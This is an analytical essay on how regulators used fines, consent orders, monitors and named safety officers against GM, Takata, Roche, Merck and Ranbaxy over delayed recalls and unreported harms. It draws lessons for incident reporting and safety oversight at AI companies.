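The law at the time allowed a penalty of up to $7,000 for every vehicle a company failed to report, but capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. At the maximum penalty, a company reached the cap at 5,000 vehicles. GM's recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. GM could have owed $15.3 billion without the cap, but the cap limited the penalty to $35 million, or about $16 per vehicle.

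GM estimated in an internal presentation that repairing the first 778,563 cars in North America would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 each (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014). The maximum penalty for failing to report the fault was less than a third of that cost. A company that is caught pays for both the repairs and the penalty, but the penalty adds little to the total.

### A switch that nobody owned

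The ignition key turned too easily in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. In 2014 GM linked the fault to at least 13 deaths. By June 2015 the count exceeded 110, according to testimony by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Senate Commerce Committee, 2015).

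GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers in February 2005. The notice warned that drivers could accidentally switch off the ignition and stall the car, and it suggested telling customers to take unessential items off their key chains. GM sent no such notice to customers.

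In March 2005 engineers brought possible solutions before two committees that considered changes to cars already in production. One committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would notice when a fault in one part affected another. A presentation to that committee listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

GM strengthened the switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, which later misled its own investigators. At a June 2014 hearing, which appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), subcommittee chairman Tim Murphy said GM took until 2009 to connect the airbag failures to the position of the key, and another four years to connect them to the switch. The switch was identified through a lawsuit, when an investigator working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt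 took two switches apart and compared them. GM had not done this in more than seven years of looking into the airbags.

*Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (NAFUSA, 2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", but he could not work out who had made the decisions. *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* (The Vindicator) describes two habits that GM staff had named. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility lay elsewhere. Engineers also did not regard stalling as a safety problem, so for years nobody at GM made the decision that would have started the five-day reporting period.

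Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. GM was paying him, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of building a defence for GM against criminal charges. It said he had left out documents showing that senior managers considered stalling a safety defect. But in September 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the fault from NHTSA from the spring of 2012, which covered the last two years of the delay, and GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle the case. Confusion can explain the early years, but it poorly explains the delay after some employees understood what the switch did to the airbags.

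### Words to avoid

In January 2008 GM gave a training session to engineers who worked on car interiors. The slides, which NHTSA later attached to its settlement with the company, list dozens of "judgment words" that staff should keep out of reports and presentations. Some are lurid, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "defect", "safety", "problem" and "serious". GM suggested that engineers replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective.

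Some of this was good advice. One slide contrasts "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" with a description of windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for several minutes, and the description is more useful to an engineer. The slides also included an instruction for staff to follow up the risks they identified.

But the slides used memos from other car makers' court cases as warnings, which suggests that lawsuits were a large part of the concern. "Safety" and "defect" are also the words that matter most under the recall law. If engineers avoid them, a committee is less likely to recognise its legal duty to report, and an outsider will find it harder to prove that the company knew about the defect.

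The slides cannot explain the decisions of 2005, because GM held the session almost three years later, for employees who designed headliners and trim. They are better evidence of how GM taught its staff to write than of why this recall was late. The slides also list reasons for earlier recalls, including "not recognizing buds of problems" and incomplete follow-through on known issues, so GM had accurately described its weaknesses but still not corrected them.

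### Seven thousand dollars a day

On 4 March 2014 NHTSA sent GM 107 questions about the delay and gave it until 3 April to answer. NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014) warned of fines of up to $7,000 for each day GM failed to respond fully, capped at $35 million. At that rate, GM would have taken more than 13 years to reach the cap.

GM said it had answered nearly 65 per cent of the questions by the deadline, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA Fines GM for Late Response to Questions*. The article adds that NHTSA usually gives car makers more time if they keep sending documents. GM wanted to wait for Valukas's investigation before answering some of the remaining questions. NHTSA's chief counsel replied that the investigation was "irrelevant to GM's legal obligation", The Fiscal Times reported, and the fine began on 4 April.

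GM and NHTSA settled on 16 May with a consent order, which resembles a consent decree except that the agency issues it and goes to court only if the company breaks it. GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million. The daily fine continued until GM handed over the report of the Valukas investigation, which NHTSA had called irrelevant six weeks before the settlement. The daily fines totaled $441,000, according to Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties. That equals $7,000 a day for the 63 days from 4 April to 5 June.

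NHTSA stopped the fine before GM had answered all of its questions. The consent order required GM to answer 12 questions in full and gave it 90 days to produce the remaining customer complaints and field reports. The fine probably kept some pressure on GM's lawyers, but after six weeks GM had still not given a complete response.

The consent order went much further into how GM made decisions. It lasted three years, although some duties have no end date. Several of the best-known changes at GM had started before it was signed.

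| Change at GM | Origin |
|---|---|
| A vice president of global vehicle safety | GM created the post in March 2014, before the daily fine began |
| Recall decisions by more senior managers | GM's own change; the order also told it to cut the number of steps before a decision |
| "Speak Up for Safety", a programme for staff to report concerns | GM had a reporting process before the order, which required it to strengthen the process and enforce its ban on retaliation |
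| 35 more safety investigators | GM announced them in June 2014 |
| No delaying a recall meeting because the cause or repair is unknown | Required by the order, with no end date |
| A monthly list for NHTSA of every safety issue under review in cars on the road | Required by the order for one year |
| Monthly and quarterly meetings with NHTSA | Required by the order |

Barra (2014), in *GM CEO Mary Barra’s Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*, presented the reporting programme, the investigators and the move to have more senior staff decide on recalls as GM's response to the crisis. General Motors (2014) also told the Senate that many changes were under way before it received Valukas's findings. The order added a requirement that GM report to an outsider, and it made some of GM's promises permanent.

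The ban on delaying recall meetings is the most useful of the new duties. GM's investigators had spent years looking for the cause of the airbag failures while the cars stayed on the road. The order requires GM to consider a recall even if nobody can yet explain the fault. AI companies often cannot explain why a model misbehaves, so a similar rule would matter at least as much to them.

Jeff Boyer, the safety chief, reported to the head of vehicle engineering but also briefed chief executive Mary Barra and the board, according to Automotive Fleet. Barra said he had the authority to clear any obstacle in his way. The order required him to attend meetings with NHTSA but did not give him the power to recall a car or stop a launch.

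### Takata and the two million pages

Takata made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas. In some of them, years of heat and humidity could damage the ammonium nitrate propellant, causing the canister to burst and send metal fragments into the driver or passenger. NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2014 and issued two special orders that autumn.

Takata sent NHTSA 2.4 million pages of documents, according to Consumerist's *Takata To Be Fined $14K Per Day Until It Cooperates With Airbag* (2015). On 20 February 2015, NHTSA complained in a letter, quoted by Blouin News, that the company had not explained this "deluge of documents", and fined it $7,000 a day for each of the two orders.

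Bradbury (2015), a lawyer for Takata, replied five days later that the company was "stunned". He wrote that it had answered every substantive question on time and supplied an index on 4 February, and that its engineers had briefed investigators for two days that month. He added that he knew of no rule requiring a company to explain each unclear document.

NHTSA's request was broad, as Bradbury said, so a vast reply was to be expected. But a few important test results are hard to find among millions of pages, and Takata knew better than NHTSA where they were. In November 2015, Takata admitted that it had not explained certain documents in time.

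The daily fine ended on 18 May 2015, when Takata declared a defect in four groups of inflators and signed a first consent order. NHTSA agreed not to seek daily penalties from that date. The fine had run for 87 days, so Takata could have owed at most about $1.2 million. A second consent order, in November, lists no separate sum for those days and appears to include them in a much larger penalty.

### A monitor inside the company

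The November order set that penalty at $200 million, but Takata had to pay only $70 million of it for certain, in six instalments up to October 2020. Parts of the other $130 million would fall due if Takata missed deadlines for phasing out inflators, signed new contracts for them, or turned out to have broken the law in ways it had not disclosed. The first undisclosed violation would cost $5 million, the second $10 million and the third $20 million. This gave Takata a reason to disclose every violation before signing, since NHTSA could charge extra only for those it learned about later.

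NHTSA found that Takata had produced test reports with selective, incomplete or inaccurate data, so it appointed an independent monitor for five years at Takata's expense. The monitor could read the company's internal documents in the United States, interview staff and run a telephone line for anonymous reports. Takata had to adopt the monitor's recommendations unless NHTSA agreed otherwise.

Takata also had to appoint a chief safety officer who reported directly to the board, a more independent position than Boyer's at GM. The officer could oversee compliance with the new procedures, but if the officer and the monitor disagreed, the monitor's view prevailed. The order kept the monitor out of most decisions about product development, engineering and investment. It also limited the monitor to Takata's activities in the United States, although the parent company was in Japan.

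NHTSA banned new US contracts for the inflators. It gave Takata until the end of 2018 to show that the older type, which had no drying agent, was safe, and until the end of 2019 to do the same for the newer type. If Takata failed, NHTSA could order recalls without first proving what caused the ruptures. Takata had studied the problem for at least eight years without definitely establishing the cause, so waiting for proof would have rewarded slow research.

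The order also shows how hard it is to withdraw a physical product. Takata could keep supplying the older inflators during the phase-out, even as replacement parts for cars already under recall, because car makers still needed them. GM faced a similar difficulty and had to give NHTSA a schedule for producing new switches.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) called the $200 million too little for the harm and demanded criminal penalties. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to compensate car makers. It filed for bankruptcy that June, when $50 million of its $70 million civil penalty was not yet due.

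### Were the daily fines worth anything?

| | General Motors | Takata |
|---|---|---|
| Fine per day | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Cap | $35 million | $70 million |
| Length | 63 days | At most 87 days |
| Total | $441,000 | At most about $1.2 million |
| Penalty under the consent order | $35 million | $70 million, plus up to $130 million |
| Criminal settlement | $900 million | $1 billion |

GM estimated that the repair would cost $53 per car, so one day's fine of $7,000 would pay for 132 cars. Repairing all the recalled cars in the United States would cost about $116 million, roughly 260 times what GM paid in daily fines. If replacing a Takata inflator cost $100, one day's fine of $14,000 would cover 140 cars, while a recall of one million cars would cost $100 million.

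Even a short delay to a recall can save a company more than these fines cost. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, putting off a bill of $116 million saves about $16,000 a day. A company that is still hiding a fault could therefore save money by paying $7,000 a day for refusing to answer questions, as long as this delayed the recall. GM was not making this choice in April 2014, because it had already announced its recall when the fine began.

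The fines attracted attention, and Fortune (2014) reported the running total of GM's, which had reached $28,000 by 9 April. But both companies were already in the news because people had died, and GM's chief executive had testified to Congress before the company's fine began. A missed deadline also allowed NHTSA to ask the Justice Department to sue, and that threat probably worried lawyers more than the money did.

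The evidence that daily fines worked is somewhat stronger for Takata than for GM, because NHTSA stopped the fine on the same day that Takata declared the defects. Ending the fine may have been a small part of the agreement. But at $14,000 a day, the fine alone is unlikely to have persuaded Takata to recall millions of inflators. NHTSA had also expanded its investigation four days after imposing the fine, and it had the power to order a recall.

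Neither fine explains why GM and Takata changed who made safety decisions. GM appointed its safety chief before its fine started, and Takata's safety officer and monitor were introduced by the second consent order, more than five months after its fine had stopped. Publicity and the prospect of criminal charges are more likely causes at GM, which was reorganising before it agreed to anything with NHTSA.

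### Why GM recalled so many cars in 2014

On 16 June 2014 GM announced its 39th recall since January, by Murphy's count, and its total for the year reached 84. A senator told a July hearing that some people saw the record number as a problem but "I see it as a good sign", according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

The timing suggests GM was mainly clearing old problems. It had expanded the ignition recall from 619,122 vehicles to more than two million by the end of March, before the fine or the consent order. The June recall covered cars going back to the 2000 model year, which had another ignition switch that a heavy key could turn. The order gave GM until September to report on its improved methods for finding defects, so those methods cannot explain most of the recalls announced by June. GM had more investigators, but they probably found many of the faults in files the company already had.

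GM's managers may also have lowered their threshold for a recall because nobody wanted to be the next to leave a dangerous car on the road. Announcing several recalls while its reputation was already poor may also have hurt the company less. Research on recall timing has examined this question.

If detection improved, later recalls would come sooner after the first report of a fault and would involve newer cars. The number of recalls alone is a poor measure, because it rises both when a company finds faults sooner and when it finally admits to ones it has known about for years. NHTSA could also miss faults. *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014) lists chances the agency had to identify the switch defect from information it already held.

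## Roche and Vioxx: reporting the harms of medicines

Medicines regulators rely on pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm after a medicine goes on sale, to avoid missing dangers the way NHTSA missed the one in GM's switch. Drug companies do much of this work, under rules about what to report, how soon, and who is responsible. In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had left about 80,000 reports unassessed. A decade earlier, the American company Merck gave its regulator worrying trial results about the painkiller Vioxx, but the regulator could not order Merck to put a warning on the label.

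### From one report to a withdrawal

A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that harms one user in 10,000. Regulators therefore rely on reports from ordinary use. In the EU, a report goes through these steps:

1. A patient, doctor or pharmacist tells the company about a problem. The report is valid if it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a medicine and a suspected reaction.
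2. Staff decide whether the reaction is serious, which means that it caused death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or was otherwise medically important.
3. They consider the cause. If somebody reports a reaction unprompted, staff generally treat the medicine as a suspect. If the report comes from a programme that the company organised, they must first judge whether the medicine could have been responsible.
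4. The company sends serious cases to the EU's database within 15 days and other cases within 90.
5. The company and the authorities search the accumulated reports for patterns.
6. If they find one, the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can recommend a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. For larger concerns there is a referral, which the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes of the meeting on 4-7 November 2013* (2013) describe as a scientific assessment of a medicine or a whole class of medicines.

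The 15 days begin when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, receives the basic facts. A drug company therefore can't gain time by delaying a decision about what the report means, as a car maker might.

One common way to search for patterns is to calculate the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of this medicine's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of all other medicines' reports that mention it)

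Suppose a medicine has 2,000 reports, of which 60 (3 per cent) mention a heart attack, compared with 1 per cent of reports for other medicines. The ratio is 3. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the difference passes a statistical test. The ratio doesn't prove that the medicine caused the heart attacks, and it doesn't measure a user's risk, because most reactions go unreported.

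Unread reports can hide such a pattern. If the company forwarded all its other reports but only 30 of the 60 about heart attacks, the share would fall to about 1.5 per cent and the ratio to 1.5, too low to attract attention. If half the reports of every kind were missing, the ratio would still be 3. Missing reports therefore do the most damage when they involve one kind of harm more than others.

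### The qualified person

Every company that sells medicines in the EU must name a qualified person for pharmacovigilance who lives and works in the EU and is always available. This person sets up and maintains the company's safety system and deals with the authorities. The EU's *Minimum requirements for the quality systems for the performance of pharmacovigilance activities* oblige the company to give the person "sufficient authority to influence the performance of the quality system". The company must set out the person's duties in a job description and show their position in an organisational chart. A qualified person who is not a doctor must have help from somebody with medical training.

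| Matter | What the rules require | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reports | Serious cases within 15 days | Whether a report from its own programme points to the medicine as a possible cause |
| Search for patterns | Monitor the data and report new risks | Many of the methods and thresholds |
| Qualified person | A named individual with enough authority | Whom this person reports to, and who wins a disagreement |
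| Staff | Enough trained people, with training records for inspectors | How many people that is |
| Contractors | The company remains responsible | Which work to hand over and how to check it |

An inspector can ask to see the job description and chart, and can question the person named in them. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable right to examine the authority of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The qualified person has the power "to influence" the safety system, but the rules don't let this person withdraw a medicine or stop a launch over management's objections. That power is less necessary because a medicine cannot go on sale until a public authority approves it.

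### Eighty thousand unassessed reports

Roche missed a very large number of reports of harm even though it had a qualified person. The reports came from Access Solutions, a programme in which Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech, helped patients with insurance and funding for its medicines. The British medicines regulator found that Genentech and a contractor, McKesson, had received reports of harm and not passed them on, according to the High Court judgment in *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014). Some of the unassessed reports dated back to 1997 (*EMA acts on alleged deficiencies in Roche's reporting of medicines safety*, Drug Discovery News).

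The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), found the problem during a routine inspection from January to March 2012. It made three "critical" findings, the most severe grade. In June the European Medicines Agency announced that about 80,000 reports had never been assessed to see whether Roche should send them to EU authorities. They included 15,161 deaths.

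Those deaths, about 19 per cent of the total, were not necessarily side effects. Several of Roche's main products treat cancer, and Access Solutions recorded every death among its patients because it managed their insurance payments and deliveries. Other reports may have reached the authorities through doctors. The EMA also identified problems with around 23,000 reports in Roche's own systems and around 600 from clinical trials. A Roche spokesman later said the figure of 80,000 had come down to around 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. The EMA had listed its 23,000 separately, so it is unclear whether the spokesman was counting the same reports.

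The EMA gave Roche until 27 June, six days after the announcement, to submit a plan for assessing every outstanding report and preventing a repeat. The following year, Genentech found another 1.2 million records connected with Access Solutions that might contain safety information, and Roche told the EMA about them. The MHRA brought forward a second inspection as a result.

The European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the medicines involved in November 2013. It found no important new safety concerns and did not change its advice to patients. Roche was still submitting data then, but the agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reported in July 2016 that a later review of that data had reached the same conclusion. The missing reports therefore appear to have contained no evidence of a major danger, although Roche could not have known that without reading them.

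### A large penalty that nobody paid

The European Medicines Agency (2012) announced on 23 October that it would investigate whether Roche had failed to meet its duties for 19 medicines. This was the EU's first procedure under a 2007 regulation on penalties for drug companies, and the European Commission would decide on any penalty.

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007* allowed the European Commission to fine a company up to 5 per cent of its annual EU turnover. If the breach continued, the Commission could add a daily penalty of up to 2.5 per cent of average daily turnover, with no overall cap. European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* put Roche's maximum fine at $685 million. This implies annual EU turnover of $13.7 billion and a daily penalty of up to about $940,000, 134 times what GM paid per day. At that rate, the daily penalties would have equalled the maximum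 fine after two years.

Under the EU regulation, the Commission could start a daily penalty only in a final decision that Roche had broken the rules. Roche could therefore avoid the penalty by correcting its failures before the Commission decided, and it had plenty of time to do so. NHTSA, by contrast, could fine GM from the day after GM missed a deadline.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The EMA opens the procedure |
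| April 2014 | The EMA sends its first report to the Commission |
| July 2015 | The Commission returns the file for more investigation |
| July 2016 | The EMA sends a second report |
| 15 December 2017 | The Commission closes the case without a penalty |

The procedure took more than five years. The EMA had never run one before and had no inspectors of its own, so an MHRA employee joined it temporarily to help. The regulation required the Commission either to send formal charges within 18 months of the EMA's request or to explain why it had not. The Commission closed the case about two weeks before that deadline, counting from the second report.

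The European Commission's closure notice, *Pharma investigations* (2017), confirms that Roche received no penalty. The Commission was satisfied with the company's remedial work, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, adds that Roche had accepted the findings and made a long-term commitment to improve its safety system.

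The Commission may also have doubted that the courts would uphold a fine. Covington's *The New EU Rules on Financial Penalties for Pharma Companies* (2019) argues that the penalty rules were defective and that judges would probably have annulled any fine. The Commission had drawn up the list of punishable duties itself, although EU law arguably reserved that choice for the Parliament and Council. The rules also seemed to cover only the subsidiary that held the licences, not its parent company, and did not give the EU courts full power to review a fine. Covington represented Roche, so it had an interest in arguing this, but the EU changed the law on all three points in January 2019. A company can now face a penalty for breaching any of 22 listed duties, and the Commission can fine its parent.

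### What Roche changed

Roche said it had worked to correct the deficiencies as quickly as possible and to improve its safety and compliance systems. Outsiders can verify that Roche supplied the additional data and that the EMA's safety committee assessed it. But the investigation was confidential, so the public cannot see whether Roche gave its qualified person more authority or changed how Genentech supervised contractors.

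In its second inspection, in October and November 2013, the MHRA again made two critical findings. It told the EMA that Roche had co-operated fully but had not been fully diligent in carrying out the agreed corrections. Roche had still not finished them twenty months after the first inspection and a year into a procedure that could have cost it $685 million.

The effect of the possible fine is hard to separate from that of ordinary supervision. The EMA demanded the plan in June 2012, four months before it formally opened the penalty procedure, but the Commission had requested that procedure on 8 June. Roche also depended on the EMA and the Commission for permission to sell the 19 medicines. British law makes some reporting failures a crime, though the MHRA decided in July 2012 not to refer its findings for a possible criminal investigation. Roche would have had strong reasons to clear the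 backlog even if its lawyers thought the fine unenforceable.

The regulation did give Roche a reason to be open, because the Commission had to consider good faith, diligence and co-operation, as well as obstruction or deceit, when setting a fine. Roche reported the 1.2 million additional records and eventually paid no fine.

Roche sued over the second inspection, complaining that the MHRA had not told it how closely the inspectors were working with the EMA on the penalty case. In the Court of Appeal, its barrister argued that a warning would have let Roche consider "a less frank and more defensive attitude", as Sales (2015) put it in *Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*. The judges rejected the complaint because the inspectors had told Roche at the opening meetings that the penalty case might draw on their findings, and the law made this obvious anyway.

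Roche gave no details of anything it would have withheld, so the case is not evidence of concealment. A company trying to win a lawsuit also has reason to exaggerate how much a warning would have mattered. But Roche described a real difficulty for any authority that both fixes problems and punishes them. Inspectors learn most when staff speak freely, and staff have less reason to do so if their answers can be used as evidence for a fine.

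### Vioxx and the label that Merck negotiated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. To test this, Merck gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx, at twice the usual long-term dose, or an older painkiller, naproxen. By March 2000, Merck knew that Vioxx had roughly halved serious stomach problems. But 20 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

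Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial could not rule this out because no group took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 per cent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With only 24 heart attacks in total, chance could have exaggerated the difference, so the result justified a warning and another trial more clearly than it justified a withdrawal.

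Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the article it published that November reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck said the other three had occurred after a cut-off date, but the journal's editors later criticised the omission. The FDA already had the complete figures, so its difficulty was acting on them.

In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers recommended telling doctors about the heart attacks. In October the agency proposed putting the information in the "Warnings" section of the label. Merck objected, and in April 2002, 14 months after the advisers' meeting, the two sides settled on the less prominent "Precautions" section. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency had no authority to dictate the wording and had to negotiate it.

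The FDA had criticised Merck in September 2001 for promotion that played down the heart findings, and it could start proceedings to withdraw a drug's approval. But withdrawal would have taken Vioxx away from patients it helped, so it was not a credible threat in a dispute over where to print a paragraph. Merck also had a financial reason to delay, because Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year. If a prominent warning would have cut sales by a tenth, each month of delay was worth about $20 million in revenue.

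The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Merck gave 2,586 people either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other problems caused by blood clots, compared with 26 on the placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could no longer explain the difference. The safety monitors recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning of the result.

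No authority had ordered the withdrawal. Merck's chief executive said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label. Merck's shares lost about a quarter of their value that day, and the company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate depends on assumptions about how risk varied with dose, but even the lower figure suggests that the drug harmed many patients in the years between the two trials.

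Merck could act within days once management decided to, even with stocks already in pharmacies. The delay arose because it took four years to get a result that management could not explain away. Doctors' reports were unlikely to settle whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor can't tell whether a painkiller caused a particular patient's.

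### The powers Congress added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA several options between asking a company for a change and removing its product:

- It can order a new safety warning.
- It can require a company to run a study or trial after approval if there are signs of a serious risk. Previously it had generally relied on companies' promises.
- It can require a risk management programme, for example one that limits a drug to trained prescribers or patients who undergo regular tests.

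The Act also told the FDA to build a system for searching insurance and medical records, with a target of 100 million patients by 2012. The system made the agency less dependent on voluntary reports.

A company that receives notice of a label change now has 30 days to propose wording or object. Talks then last up to 30 days unless the FDA extends them, and the FDA has 15 more days to issue an order. An order could therefore come 75 days after the notice. In the Vioxx case, about six months passed between the FDA's proposed label and the agreement. The new timetable would have cut that by perhaps three or four months, but it would not have shortened the eight months the FDA took to make its proposal after its advisers met.

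Fines under the Act start at up to $250,000 and can double every 30 days while the company continues to disobey, up to $10 million for one proceeding, which Vioxx earned in a day and a half. A company in breach also may not legally sell the drug, which is a stronger sanction. The threat to stop sales is more believable than it was in 2001, because the company can lift the ban by printing the warning.

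### What AI companies could copy

Some AI laws already require companies to report serious incidents, and two requirements from the medicines system would suit them well. The first is a deadline that begins when anyone receives a report, rather than when a committee has agreed that it is important. The second is a named person whose authority an inspector can check. The Roche case suggests extending both requirements to contractors and business customers. Many people use an AI model through another company's app and complain to that company, just as patients spoke to McKesson rather than to Roche.

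The search for patterns is harder to copy. Drug companies sort reactions with a shared medical dictionary, so heart attacks in Spain and Japan are recorded as the same type of event. AI companies have no equivalent for harms such as delusion or emotional dependence. If one company records a harm as "dependence" and another records the same harm as "excessive use", a reporting ratio across their products means little.

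A regulator can also use prescriptions and sales to estimate how many people take a medicine. An AI company can count accounts and messages, but several people may share an account, one person may have several, and nobody can count the users of a model whose weights are public. Some of the people harmed are not users, such as those whose photographs Grok altered to make them appear undressed.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to report because chatbots have no standard dose, whereas every 25-milligram tablet of Vioxx contained the same amount of the same drug. One user may ask a chatbot for a recipe while another talks to it for six hours a night, and the company may change the model between the two conversations without renaming it. A report of harm would need to include at least the exact version, the length of use and any instructions the app's operator had given the model.

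AI companies do have some advantages over drug companies in detecting harm. They often hold a record of the conversation, whereas a drug company has to ask what the patient took and when. They can also randomly assign users to different versions of a product, as many already do to test new features. With enough users and a reliable way to measure the harm, such a comparison could detect an increase in something as common as poor sleep or low mood, which individual reports would probably miss. Merck needed more than four years to obtain a comparison of Vioxx with a placebo. An AI company could start one much faster if it wanted to know the result or if an authority could require the test.

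## Ranbaxy and Philips: sales bans supervised by a court

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a new warning or another trial. When it no longer trusts a company's factories or records, it can seek a consent decree, an older and harsher measure that stops production until the agency is satisfied. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, accepted one in 2012 after the US government found false test data in its drug applications. Two years later, inspectors found staff at another Ranbaxy plant retesting failed materials until they passed. Philips, the Dutch health technology company, accepted a decree in 2024 over breathing machines whose foam could break down and enter users' lungs.

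### How an FDA decree works

The FDA asks the Justice Department to sue, and the government and the company usually agree on terms before a judge sees them. Medtrade's *The Philips Respironics Consent Decree* (2024) reports that the government filed its complaint against Philips on 4 April 2024 and that the court issued the decree on 9 April. Since then, disobeying the decree has been contempt of court.

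The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) set these steps for two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, Paonta Sahib and Dewas:

1. Ranbaxy stops making drugs there for the US market.
2. It hires an outside expert, who must have no other ties to the company, to inspect the plant.
3. The expert certifies to the FDA that Ranbaxy has corrected every violation raised since August 2003.
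4. Ranbaxy reports its corrections, and the FDA can inspect the plant itself.
5. The FDA writes to say that the plant appears to comply, and sales can resume. Silence from the agency doesn't count as permission.
6. An outside auditor inspects at least every six months for a year, then at least annually for four more.

Ranbaxy paid the expert, who might therefore have been tempted to be lenient. To counter this, the decree required the expert to tell the FDA about any dispute with Ranbaxy within 15 days, and allowed the expert and the FDA to meet without the company present.

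The court makes the decree enforceable, but the FDA administers it, and the judge has a small role. The FDA can order a recall or another shutdown, and Ranbaxy must obey even while it challenges the order. The court can overturn the FDA's decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious, and it considers only the documents the agency had at the time.

The decree sets the sums Ranbaxy would owe for breaches, which fall due when the government asks the court for them. Ranbaxy would owe $15,000 for each day of a violation at a listed plant, plus $15,000 for each violation, so one violation that lasted a year would cost about $5.5 million. If Ranbaxy sold drugs from those plants in breach of the decree, it would also owe twice their retail value. These payments are capped at $10 million a year in total.

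A penalty of twice the retail value deters better than a flat daily sum because it grows with sales. If the government has more than an even chance of proving the breach, the expected penalty exceeds the most the company could earn from the sales. But the annual limit stops the penalty from growing once the year's illegal sales pass $5 million, though the limit resets every January, unlike the cap in the Grok case.

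False statements carried a higher penalty of up to $3 million for each one in an application to sell a drug, with a separate limit of $30 million a year. The first company to apply for a generic version of a medicine can also win 180 days without competition from other generic makers, and losing this head start could hurt Ranbaxy far more than the fine. Ranbaxy gave up any claim to it on three drugs when it accepted the decree, and risked losing it on five others if it missed various deadlines. If Ranbaxy made a new false statement in a drug's application, it would lose the head start on that drug as soon as the FDA gave notice, without a judge's involvement.

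### The power to reject a batch

US manufacturing rules require every drug maker to have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and each finished batch. Production managers may not ship a batch the unit has rejected. The unit must also investigate unexplained failures, even after the batch has left the factory. It has more authority than the qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is only empowered to influence a company's safety system.

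The unit's members still work for the manufacturer, though, and a rejected batch costs their employer money. Their veto also depends on reliable test results. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, Ranbaxy had backdated tests, submitted results to the FDA for samples that did not exist, and failed to investigate signs that drugs did not meet their specifications.

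Much of the evidence came from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy director who filed a whistleblower suit in April 2007. The FDA blocked imports from Paonta Sahib and Dewas in September 2008, but the decree came more than three years later. In 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*. That is 50 times the annual limit on the decree's daily damages. Thakur received about $48.6 million from the settlement, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

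The decree added a second veto by requiring Ranbaxy to open an office of data reliability in the United States, whose head could "approve or prohibit" every drug application the company sent to the FDA. The GM and Takata orders did not give GM's safety chief or Takata's safety officer a comparable power. Ranbaxy's data officer reported directly to the managing director and at least once a year to the board. If the officer recommended withdrawing an application or disciplining an employee, the FDA had to be told within five days, so management could not quietly ignore the advice.

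Employees could report suspicions to the officer anonymously, and Ranbaxy had to remove from positions of authority over FDA matters anyone who had knowingly directed or condoned false data. The decree also named the managing director, the head of quality and the head of the Americas business as defendants, although the first two had taken their jobs after the alleged misconduct. It bound these defendants personally for as long as they worked at Ranbaxy.

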